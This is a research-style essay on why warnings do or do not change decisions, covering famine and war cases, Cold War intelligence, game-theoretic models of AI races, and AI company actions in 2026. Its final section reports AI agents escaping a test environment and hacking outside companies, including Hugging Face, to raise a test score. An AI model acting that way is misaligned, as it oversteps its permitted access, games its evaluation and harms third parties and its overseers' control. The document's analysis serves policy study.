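At the March 2025 workshop in Brussels, organisers presented a survey of policymakers. Schvitz and colleagues report that most respondents regularly used quantitative data but few used AI tools. Obstacles included a lack of time, training and data access, and doubts about data quality. Officials at a workshop on early warning are probably more interested in forecasts than their colleagues are, so the survey may overstate how widely governments use data.

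Speakers at the workshop, however, said that early attempts to forecast violence with random forests had received little attention from policymakers. They said many officials responsible for particular countries lacked the skills to interpret data, and some decision-makers preferred intelligence from human sources. Officials also wanted to know who was fighting, where, and how many people the violence would affect, which they couldn't learn from a probability.

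The British foreign ministry commissioned the model whose estimated savings appear in the previous section. Ruggieri, Mueller and colleagues intended it as a benchmark for internal debates about which countries to prioritise and when to act. They used it to argue that the ministry should stay engaged in countries where fighting had recently stopped, and rethink its development work in those at highest risk. The estimated savings come from a simulation, so they are not evidence that the model changed a decision or prevented a war.

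Germany's foreign ministry has begun working more closely with the researchers. In September 2025 it co-organised a Berlin symposium that a research centre at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich had previously run alone. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium on Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports that participants repeatedly said forecasts are valuable only if people can understand, trust and act on them.

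In June 2026 the United Nations Development Programme launched INFORM Warning, which assesses the risk of crises around the world over the next 12 months. Participants at the launch used its forecasts to decide where to send resources in a simulation. The organisers built the system because aid and peace organisations have more and more forecasts but struggle to turn them into timely decisions.

The UN launched the system at the Data for Peace conference, which drew 150 people to Stockholm and more than 1,500 registrations for its online day. *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, the Center on International Cooperation's report on the conference, came out in September 2026. It examines whether the field is "finally closing the gap between warning and action", and what trust, accountability and political will that would take. One of its three authors works for VIEWS, so people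 who build these systems evidently still see the gap as unsolved.

### What the cuts since 2025 have closed

Even the first level of uptake is no longer secure. The NYU Center on International Cooperation estimates that humanitarian funding fell $32 billion short in 2025. Participants in the Brussels workshop reported that programmes had been discontinued and that the data forecasters rely on had been interrupted. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 conference described substantial cuts to conflict prevention.

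The United States made some of the most visible cuts. After the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) went offline for several months. The US government had funded it since the 1980s, and aid agencies around the world used its forecasts. Later that year the State Department closed its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which analysed the risk of conflict and worked to prevent it. Closing such an office removes people who read the warnings as well as people who write them, so restoring the data alone would not repair the system.

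### Why officials ignore warnings

The most detailed research on this question is Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2019). King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) says that Meyer was puzzled by the claim, common after disasters such as the Rwandan genocide, that leaders had ignored good warnings. He suspected that people exaggerated how good the warnings had been and underestimated how hard it was for leaders to know whom to believe.

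The researchers compared how three states and three international organisations received warnings about four conflicts. The cases ranged from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. They looked at warnings from people inside governments, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts, and from outsiders, such as foreign correspondents and aid workers. They also followed cases over time to study changes in how warnings were received.

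The book treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), examines when warnings get policymakers to pay more attention, change their minds and prepare to act. A warning can get policymakers to pay more attention without changing their minds or getting them to prepare.

According to *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), how persuasive a warning was depended heavily on who gave it. Successful warners tended to have a good record, know the decision-makers personally, understand their priorities and share their broad political outlook. They were also willing to take professional risks. In 2004, for example, the UN official Mukesh Kapila risked his career by warning about Darfur on BBC radio.

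Timing mattered partly because leaders judge a new danger by the last similar one. Many British officials remembered the government being accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which may have made them slower to take the coronavirus seriously in 2020. Leaders in many Asian countries had planned for more dangerous viruses.

Many of the warnings in the study were vague or heavily hedged. Meyer advises warners to say how likely the event is, when it might happen, how bad it could be and why it matters to the person they are warning. One of the most successful warnings in the study described human suffering but also mentioned evangelical Christian voters and the possible damage at the next election.

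The best warnings came with actions the recipient could take immediately, preferably several to choose from. This creates a dilemma, because a warner who recommends something politically impossible loses credibility. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, British officials did not examine a lockdown in depth because they considered it inconceivable.

These findings can help designers of warning systems persuade leaders, but a persuasive warning can still be wrong. An adviser who shares a leader's outlook may also share the leader's blind spots. A statistical model has no personal relationship with leaders, so its makers need someone leaders trust to present its results. Sweijs and Teer recommend giving senior officials a one-page memo and a spoken briefing, and caution that relying heavily on data may alienate them.

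Research on early warning has had some influence. *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, a case study from REF, Britain's assessment of university research, reports that the findings of the project it describes featured prominently in a report on preventing atrocities. The European Parliament then endorsed many of that report's recommendations. Yet Bressan still described weak follow-through in 2024, so endorsing better procedures seems much easier than acting on warnings.

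### Somalia, 2010–2011

The Somali famine of 2011 followed almost a year of warnings. In August 2010, FEWS NET and a UN food-security unit began warning that the coming rains would probably be poor. The rains failed, and in March 2011 FEWS NET warned that another failure could cause famine in some areas. The next rains also failed. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and later in others.

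Hillbruner and Moloney, who worked for the two warning organisations, described this history in *When Early Warning Is Not Enough* (2012). Donors gave some money before July, but the large increase came after the UN declared a famine. Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. Many people died before the declaration.

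Donors had reasons to hesitate. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the famine area and obstructed aid agencies. The World Food Programme had suspended work in much of the south in January 2010. The United States had listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, so agencies feared prosecution if the group taxed or stole their supplies.

But the US government relaxed its rules for aid groups about two weeks after the famine declaration. Al-Shabaab still controlled the area, so the government could probably have made the same change months earlier. Bailey's Chatham House report *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) argues that officials saw more political risk in acting early than in waiting. Early aid might have reached a terrorist group or turned out to be unnecessary, while few people would have blamed an individual official for waiting.

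The response to a later crisis was more successful, though only partly. In September 2022, experts projected famine in two Somali districts by the end of the year unless aid increased. Aid did increase, and neither district crossed the famine threshold, but tens of thousands of people still died. The forecast would count as a false alarm if it were scored only by whether famine followed.

### Ukraine, 2021–2022

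The American and British warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were unusually specific. *Road to War*, the Washington Post's 2022 reconstruction, reports that intelligence officials told President Biden in October 2021 that Russia was planning a large attack. The CIA director went to Moscow in early November to warn the Russian government against it, and American officials began briefing allies.

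The American and British governments made public much of their warning about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. In early December 2021, American officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January, the British government named a Ukrainian politician and said Moscow was considering him as the leader of a puppet government. On 18 February, Biden announced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia attacked six days later.

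European governments received the same basic message. According to the Post, Britain and the Baltic states accepted it, while France and Germany were sceptical. The head of the French armed forces later told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm and that Moscow had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave by road.

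The sceptics had doubts because they remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and because the Americans did not share all the evidence behind their conclusions. They were right that an invasion would do Russia enormous harm, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would see this and hold back. Many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. A public warning can do damage even if it is correct, and it mostly harms the country under threat.

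The warnings changed decisions. Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, and Western governments prepared sanctions that they imposed within days of the invasion. Germany offered helmets in January but did not agree to send weapons until two days after the attack. The warnings did not stop the war, but they may have helped Ukraine survive its first weeks. Their effect is hard to separate from that of Russian mistakes and Ukrainian resistance.

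Statistical systems would have added little, because researchers built most of them to forecast civil wars.

### Macedonia, 1992–2001

Macedonia is one of the best-documented cases of governments acting before any fighting. In November 1992, with war under way in Bosnia, President Kiro Gligorov warned that the conflict could spread and asked the UN for observers. A UN mission visited within weeks, the Secretary-General recommended a small force, and the Security Council approved it on 11 December. About 1,000 soldiers eventually watched the borders with Serbia and Albania. It was the first UN force sent to prevent a conflict.

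Macedonia remained at peace throughout the mission. In February 1999, shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed an extension and the force left. An ethnic Albanian insurgency began two years later. EU and NATO diplomats intervened within weeks, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in August 2001. The conflict killed far fewer than 1,000 people. Meyer notes that this second effort benefited from recent lessons from the war in neighbouring Kosovo.

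Macedonia is strong evidence that a warning can change a decision, but much weaker evidence that sending the UN force prevented a war. Fighting began only after the force left, but other factors may help explain the timing. Serbia was busy with other wars in the early 1990s, and Macedonia's governments included ethnic Albanian parties. The Kosovo war of 1999 also left weapons and experienced fighters just across the border.

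### Bad warnings or unwilling leaders

Researchers disagree about the main cause of the warning-response gap. Meyer and colleagues emphasise how hard it is to produce a persuasive warning. The NYU Center on International Cooperation puts more weight on the recipients, arguing that decision-makers ask for more certainty than anyone can provide and are preoccupied with existing crises. In some places, nobody has the staff or equipment to respond quickly.

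| Case | Quality of the warning | Means to act | Did leaders act early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2011 | Repeated, and specific by March | Money available, access limited | Mostly no |
| Ukraine: France and Germany | Specific, but with some evidence withheld | Available | Mostly no |
| Ukraine: Britain | Specific, with close access to the evidence | Available | Yes |
| Macedonia, 1992 | Clear, from the country's own president | Small force, with the host's consent | Yes |

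Donors knew months ahead that a disaster in Somalia was likely, so poor warnings do not explain the inaction well, although forecasters could have been more explicit about how many people might die. The United States' failure to change its rules early is better evidence of unwillingness. Without such evidence, "lack of political will" explains very little, because people often infer it from the inaction they are trying to explain.

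Meyer's explanation fits France and Germany better. They had the means to prepare but did not believe the forecast. More precise wording would probably not have helped, since the Americans had already given a rough date and the number of troops. The Americans might have persuaded them by sharing more of the evidence and explaining why the Iraq mistake was unlikely to recur. Britain, which trusted the source and could examine the evidence, saw the same danger very differently.

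Better warnings can help when officials do not believe a forecast, but they make little difference when officials believe it and still think acting is too risky. Neither obstacle was serious in Macedonia. The country had asked for help, and the proposed action was small, specific and ready for a vote.

Four hand-picked examples can't show which obstacle is more common. Inaction isn't always a mistake, either. Sweijs and Teer warn that early action can worsen a humanitarian crisis even when the forecast is right. A useful review of an ignored warning would establish who read it, whether they believed it, what they could have done and what they expected to happen to them if they were wrong.

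### Money released by a forecast

If officials are unwilling to act when a warning arrives, governments can decide in advance what to do when a forecast crosses a set threshold, as in the UN humanitarian scheme described in the previous section. Officials then do not have to debate the response again at that point, and nobody has to take personal responsibility for a possible false alarm.

The best-known test came in Bangladesh in July 2020. A flood forecast about ten days ahead prompted agencies to prepare, and a second, about five days ahead, triggered the funding. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, many of which received the money before the flood peaked.

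*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed at lower cost.

This is much stronger evidence than anything available for conflict prevention. However, the researchers did not assign the money at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was also between receiving cash and receiving none, so it shows that the scheme helped people but not how much of the benefit came from paying them early.

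Bressan thinks the EU could adapt such schemes to conflict, with dedicated funding and longer lead times. This would be harder than it sounds. A five-day flood forecast is far more reliable than a forecast of war in a long-peaceful country, where at least four in five warnings are false. Cash still helps a poor family if the flood never comes, but an unnecessary military deployment or sanctions could do harm. Armed groups might also try to manipulate a trigger based on reported violence, a problem that flood triggers don't have.

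The safest responses to trigger automatically are small measures that would be useful anyway, such as sending mediators or supporting local peace committees. Money alone would not be enough. If donors had automatically released funds for southern Somalia in March 2011, agencies would still have risked prosecution for working in al-Shabaab's territory. An agreement to release the money would also have needed to relax the rules that created that risk.

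## Whether watching rivals calms a race or speeds it up

Rebels seldom read civil-war forecasts, but the companies and governments in an AI race would read forecasts about it. If a forecast gives a 60% chance that a rival will weaken a safety policy, a company might weaken its own first. If the company learns instead that the rival has kept to its testing schedule, it might feel less pressure to rush. Anyone who builds a system to monitor the race therefore needs to know which kinds of information calm rivals and which alarm them.

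The best-documented cases come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other for signs of a build-up or an attack. Economists and philosophers have also built models of races that vary how much the players know about each other.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States. A year later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The agencies based these figures on what Soviet industry could build, because they had little evidence of what it was building. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

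President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights. He couldn't publish them without revealing the flights, so leaks and boasts shaped the public debate. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

American satellites began returning photographs that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

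The American build-up went ahead anyway. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes in early 1961, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reports that White House advisers thought 450 would be enough. The defence secretary asked for 950 because he expected Congress to punish him for requesting fewer. The better estimate did not remove the budgets, contractors and campaign promises behind the programme.

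In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official made the correction public, announcing that the United States was far ahead. He reassured Americans, but he also showed Soviet leaders that they were behind and that the US government knew it. Many historians count the wish to catch up among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of one. Officers abroad counted lit windows in government buildings, watched for blood drives and tracked the movements of senior officials. The list of indicators eventually grew to 292.

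A 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board describes a related Soviet computer model that scored Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to about 45 percent.

Moscow had built an early-warning system, apparently without checking how often its warning signs appeared in ordinary times. A ministry's windows, for example, may be lit at night because the cleaners are at work. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated the details as confirmation.

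Historians disagree about how close this came to causing harm. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". It praised an American general, Leonard Perroots, who learned of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise his own forces' alert level.

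In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that RYAN was still under construction in 1983 and that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise.

The aircraft alert shows that some commanders took precautions, but nobody has produced a record of Soviet leaders preparing to strike first. RYAN is better evidence that a warning system can reinforce the fears of the people running it, although much of that evidence comes from one defector.

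### Counting missiles from space

In 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Tennessee that satellites had shown that earlier American guesses about Soviet missiles were far too high, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need to build.

Satellites alone did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet force grew from about four long-range land-based missiles in 1961 to more than 1,500 in 1972, while the two countries watched each other from space. Satellite monitoring was more useful once they had agreed on limits to check. In May 1972 they froze their land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

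They also set up a commission where officials could raise suspicions in private. In 1973 American analysts noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile bases, which looked like a violation. The Soviets replied that the silos were for launch control. According to a 1978 State Department report, the Americans kept collecting evidence and closed the matter in 1977. If the Americans had published the first photographs as proof of cheating, the treaty might not have survived.

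Satellites could count missile silos, but not the warheads inside each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union both fitted several warheads to each missile, and their stocks of warheads kept growing for years. Monitoring that counted only public AI releases could similarly shift competition to unreleased models.

### When knowing more makes rivals less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were surprised to find, in *Racing to the Precipice*, that teams racing to build the first powerful AI can take more risk when they know more about each other. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

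Suppose two teams can each have any capability from 0 to 2, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. The table shows the risk of disaster on average and in two particular races.

| What the teams know | All races | Close race (1.5 against 1.2) | Uneven race (1.9 against 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 25% | 5% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 70% | 0% |

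In the close race, the weaker team would drop every precaution if that let it win, which would give it a score of 1.2 at most. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, which creates a 70% risk of disaster. In the uneven race, the leader can see that its rival has no chance, so it takes every precaution. Public knowledge thus makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer.

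The averages depend on the chosen values. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, which makes cutting corners matter more, the three risks become 50%, 67% and 67%. If the teams in that narrower race also consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 42% rather than 56%.

The result also assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption and finds that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, except when small leads are highly decisive.

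Suppose two equally capable companies each have a 50% chance of winning, and one can get slightly ahead by accepting a 20% risk of disaster. If any lead guarantees victory, accepting the risk raises its chance of winning safely from 50% to 80%, so it takes the risk. If a slight lead raises its chance of winning only to 55%, its chance of winning safely falls to 44%, so it doesn't take the risk.

Companies selling similar products can all make money, so a small lead in that market is probably not decisive. A lead of a few months could matter far more if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. Publishing exactly how close the leading companies are could therefore become more dangerous as AI takes over more AI research.

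*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. When the states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. Each state then most needs to know whether its rival has paused.

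### When secrecy keeps rivals racing

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and stop developing the technology. Developing it further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger outweighs the gain from getting further ahead.

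This resembles what some company leaders say they want. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both favoured slowing down if every competitor did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

Problems arise when news of a stop arrives late. The table uses one of the paper's numerical examples. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per period, and a race lasts one period on average before disaster.

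| What happens | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops when it finds out, after one period on average | 6.9 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival finds out after one period on average | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival never finds out | 0.7 |

If news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, stopping first is worse than racing, so two firms that would both like to stop may race until disaster. Faster news makes stopping first better than an endless race, but stopping second is better still. Each firm then waits for the other to stop, which economists call a war of attrition. As news gets even faster, the advantage of stopping second shrinks and the wait gets shorter.

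Faster monitoring can also backfire if trust is low. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive, both firms can still stop on a known date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting becomes tempting enough to ruin that plan, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.6 periods, each firm does better by stopping first. The example involves two imaginary firms that can never restart, but it is a reason to worry about a monitor that is only moderately fast.

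In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists study firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, there is no danger as long as capabilities advance no faster than safety. Firms are more tempted to exceed that pace when rivals are slow to see new capabilities. In an example using the paper's formulas, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40 to each firm. Exceeding it is worth 0.34 if the rival sees this immediately and 0.41 if the rival sees it one period later. Cheating becomes the better choice at a delay of about 0.6 periods.

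Removing the delay helps only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, where openness makes it possible for the firms to sustain the safe pace. When the risk is low, they can't sustain that pace however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it despite any delay. Even when the firms can sustain the safe pace, both may still race, however short the delay.

In that middle range, restraint depends on each firm's threat to race if it catches the other cheating. Firms in the model never detect cheating that didn't happen, but a real monitor would make mistakes. If it wrongly accused a firm in 3% of quarters, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false accusation within five years, and any false accusation could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

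In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes its research findings. No company can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together. In Gan's example, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. The numbers are based on one organisation's scenario, and Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would read the findings. A monitor that reports what companies are doing, but not how they do it, would not have this effect.

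The models disagree mainly because their players learn different things. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is, which can make them take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is holding back, which can make it safe for them to hold back too. A monitor should therefore be more open about how rivals behave than about who is ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this some support. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after seeing their opponent do so. The odds rose enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

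Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, although the statistical evidence was weaker. The 338 participants were not running AI companies, and the researchers found both patterns in exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed. Still, the results suggest that publishing "your rival is cutting corners" is risky, and that publishing "you are falling behind" may be too.

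### Whether talk of a race feeds it

Some critics object to the very idea of an AI race, because companies and their allies can use it to resist regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a US Senate hearing. His prepared reply to any proposal to break up Facebook was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the US government for relief from state AI laws.

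Roussel and colleagues describe a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. In October 2025 campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely. Soon afterwards, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute cited these plans and warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China."

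A monitor would probably have recorded Alibaba's announcement as a sign that the race was speeding up, and lobbyists could have quoted the monitor too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric could encourage companies and governments to neglect safety, and could even help start a race that had not yet begun.

The best reply is that withholding information doesn't end such talk. Eisenhower kept his evidence about Soviet missiles secret, and the missile gap became an election issue. If nobody publishes careful information about Chinese AI, American politicians will still hear about it from companies that want subsidies or lighter rules. A monitor could also weaken the argument for racing by showing that a feared rival was not racing, which some specialists believe is true of China.

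This reply works only if people use the monitor's reports to check the story. A single "race index" would be easy to quote without its caveats. A statement that one company loosened one rule while three others kept theirs is harder to use as an argument against all regulation.

### Rules for publishing warnings

The companies being watched shouldn't run the monitor. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Companies that check themselves have an obvious reason to report good news, so their rivals are likely to doubt what they report.

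An independent organisation could monitor companies if it had money from several sources and staff inside each company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests using such evaluators to shorten the delay before rivals see progress. As for states, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust the same organisation. They would do better to follow the 1972 model, in which each government collected its own evidence and a joint commission discussed the disagreements.

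**What it publishes.** The table follows from the difference between conduct and position. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to safety policies, new export controls | Everyone | Immediately |
| Confirmed pauses and kept promises | Everyone | Immediately |
| Whether each party is within an agreed limit | All parties to the agreement | As soon as evaluators have checked |
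| How advanced each company's unreleased models are | Government evaluators | Continuously, in confidence |
| Chance that a named company will weaken its policy | That company and its regulator | At the start of the forecast period; everyone else at the end |
| Expected number of companies that will do so | Everyone | At the start of the forecast period |

The third row is meant to give the benefit of openness without the danger. A company that has agreed to go slowly needs only a yes or no on whether its rivals are doing the same, and doesn't need to know that one of them is two weeks behind.

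Delaying publication of forecasts about named companies makes the system harder to check, which conflicts with the testing plan described earlier. The makers could solve most of this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of each forecast on the day they make it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. When the makers release the forecast six months later, anyone can use the code to confirm that it is the original.

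A company that receives a private warning could use the time to lobby its regulator, and officials could leak the forecast. A leaked forecast of 60% would be more alarming than a published one, because readers would not see the reasoning or the system's record of false alarms. The system's makers should therefore prepare a public version of every private warning and release it as soon as a leak appears.

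If a company delays a model for safety reasons, the monitor should report this as prominently as it would report a weakened safety policy. Otherwise its readers would see only rivals speeding up, much as RYAN's officers mostly looked for signs of attack. The monitor should also report delays promptly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company gains little from stopping first if its rival finds out late. Its staff would have to confirm that each delay was for safety, since a company could present an ordinary delay as a safety measure to get credit for restraint.

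Before accusing a company of breaking a commitment, the monitor should show it the evidence and allow a few days for a reply. The company's explanation may be as simple as the Soviet one for the silos, and it will need checking just as that one did. If the monitor publishes a mistake, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original, display it as prominently as the original and keep both versions online.

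Rivals also need time to find out that a report was wrong. An agreement to slow down could require a party that suspects a violation to take its complaint to a joint commission and wait 30 days before speeding up in response. A party that did cheat would gain up to a month from this rule, so the wait should be shorter when a month's lead could be decisive.

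## Whether warnings would change decisions about AI

Leading AI companies slowed some of their work several times in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Most of these pauses came after AI systems had broken into outside computers. The companies had published forecasts of danger earlier in the year, but none announced a pause in response.

### The warnings and what followed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, describes how AI might become able to build its own successors, which could make it harder for people to keep control. By then, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause but did not pause alone, arguing that doing so would only change who was ahead. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions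 and be able to check on one another.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to get a better test score. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

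A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

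OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks in August. At the start of September, Anthropic said it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also describes new controls at both companies. OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its strongest models, according to the Chinese business report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026).

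In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states where possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. It asks each company to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. That month the White House also hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

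Amodei announced two further measures on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. The same day, OpenAI published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, raise that limit as safety methods improve, and require proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability.

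### Forecasts or incidents

The table lists the main actions and what preceded them.

| Action | What came before it | In place in early December? |
|---|---|---|
| US government restricts new models, June and July | Evidence of what the models could do | No, Anthropic's models returned after several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Incident | No |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Incidents | No |
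| OpenAI pauses its strongest models, September | A need for safety work | No |
| Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | Incident and faster progress | Yes |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | A series of incidents | Yes, but it is voluntary |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Concern about faster progress | Yes, until at least January |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Same | Yes, but it is only days old |

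Forecasts alone did little to change decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The June report made a similar case at length, but nobody paused. Some internal warnings also failed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

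Politicians also responded to incidents. Gottheimer cited the escapes when he backed the employees' statement on 4 August (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The sponsors of three state laws also cited them in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which calls recent AI misbehaviour a "warning shot".

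Forecasts can still help. The July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it gave other companies no obvious reason to change their plans. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After the incident had made the danger believable, this forecast made it seem large enough to justify slowing down.

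Anthropic's latest training delay is the best evidence that a company can act before something goes wrong. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted it. But the company announced the delay on the last day of the month in which training was due to start, so outsiders can't easily distinguish it from an ordinary one. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety projects, which the evaluators now working inside the company could confirm.

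The US government began to act as a gatekeeper for new models before the July incident. It did so after Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A demonstration of what a model can do may therefore persuade people even when no harm has occurred. The makers of a race monitor should attach such evidence to their forecasts wherever they can, because a probability alone is easier to dismiss.

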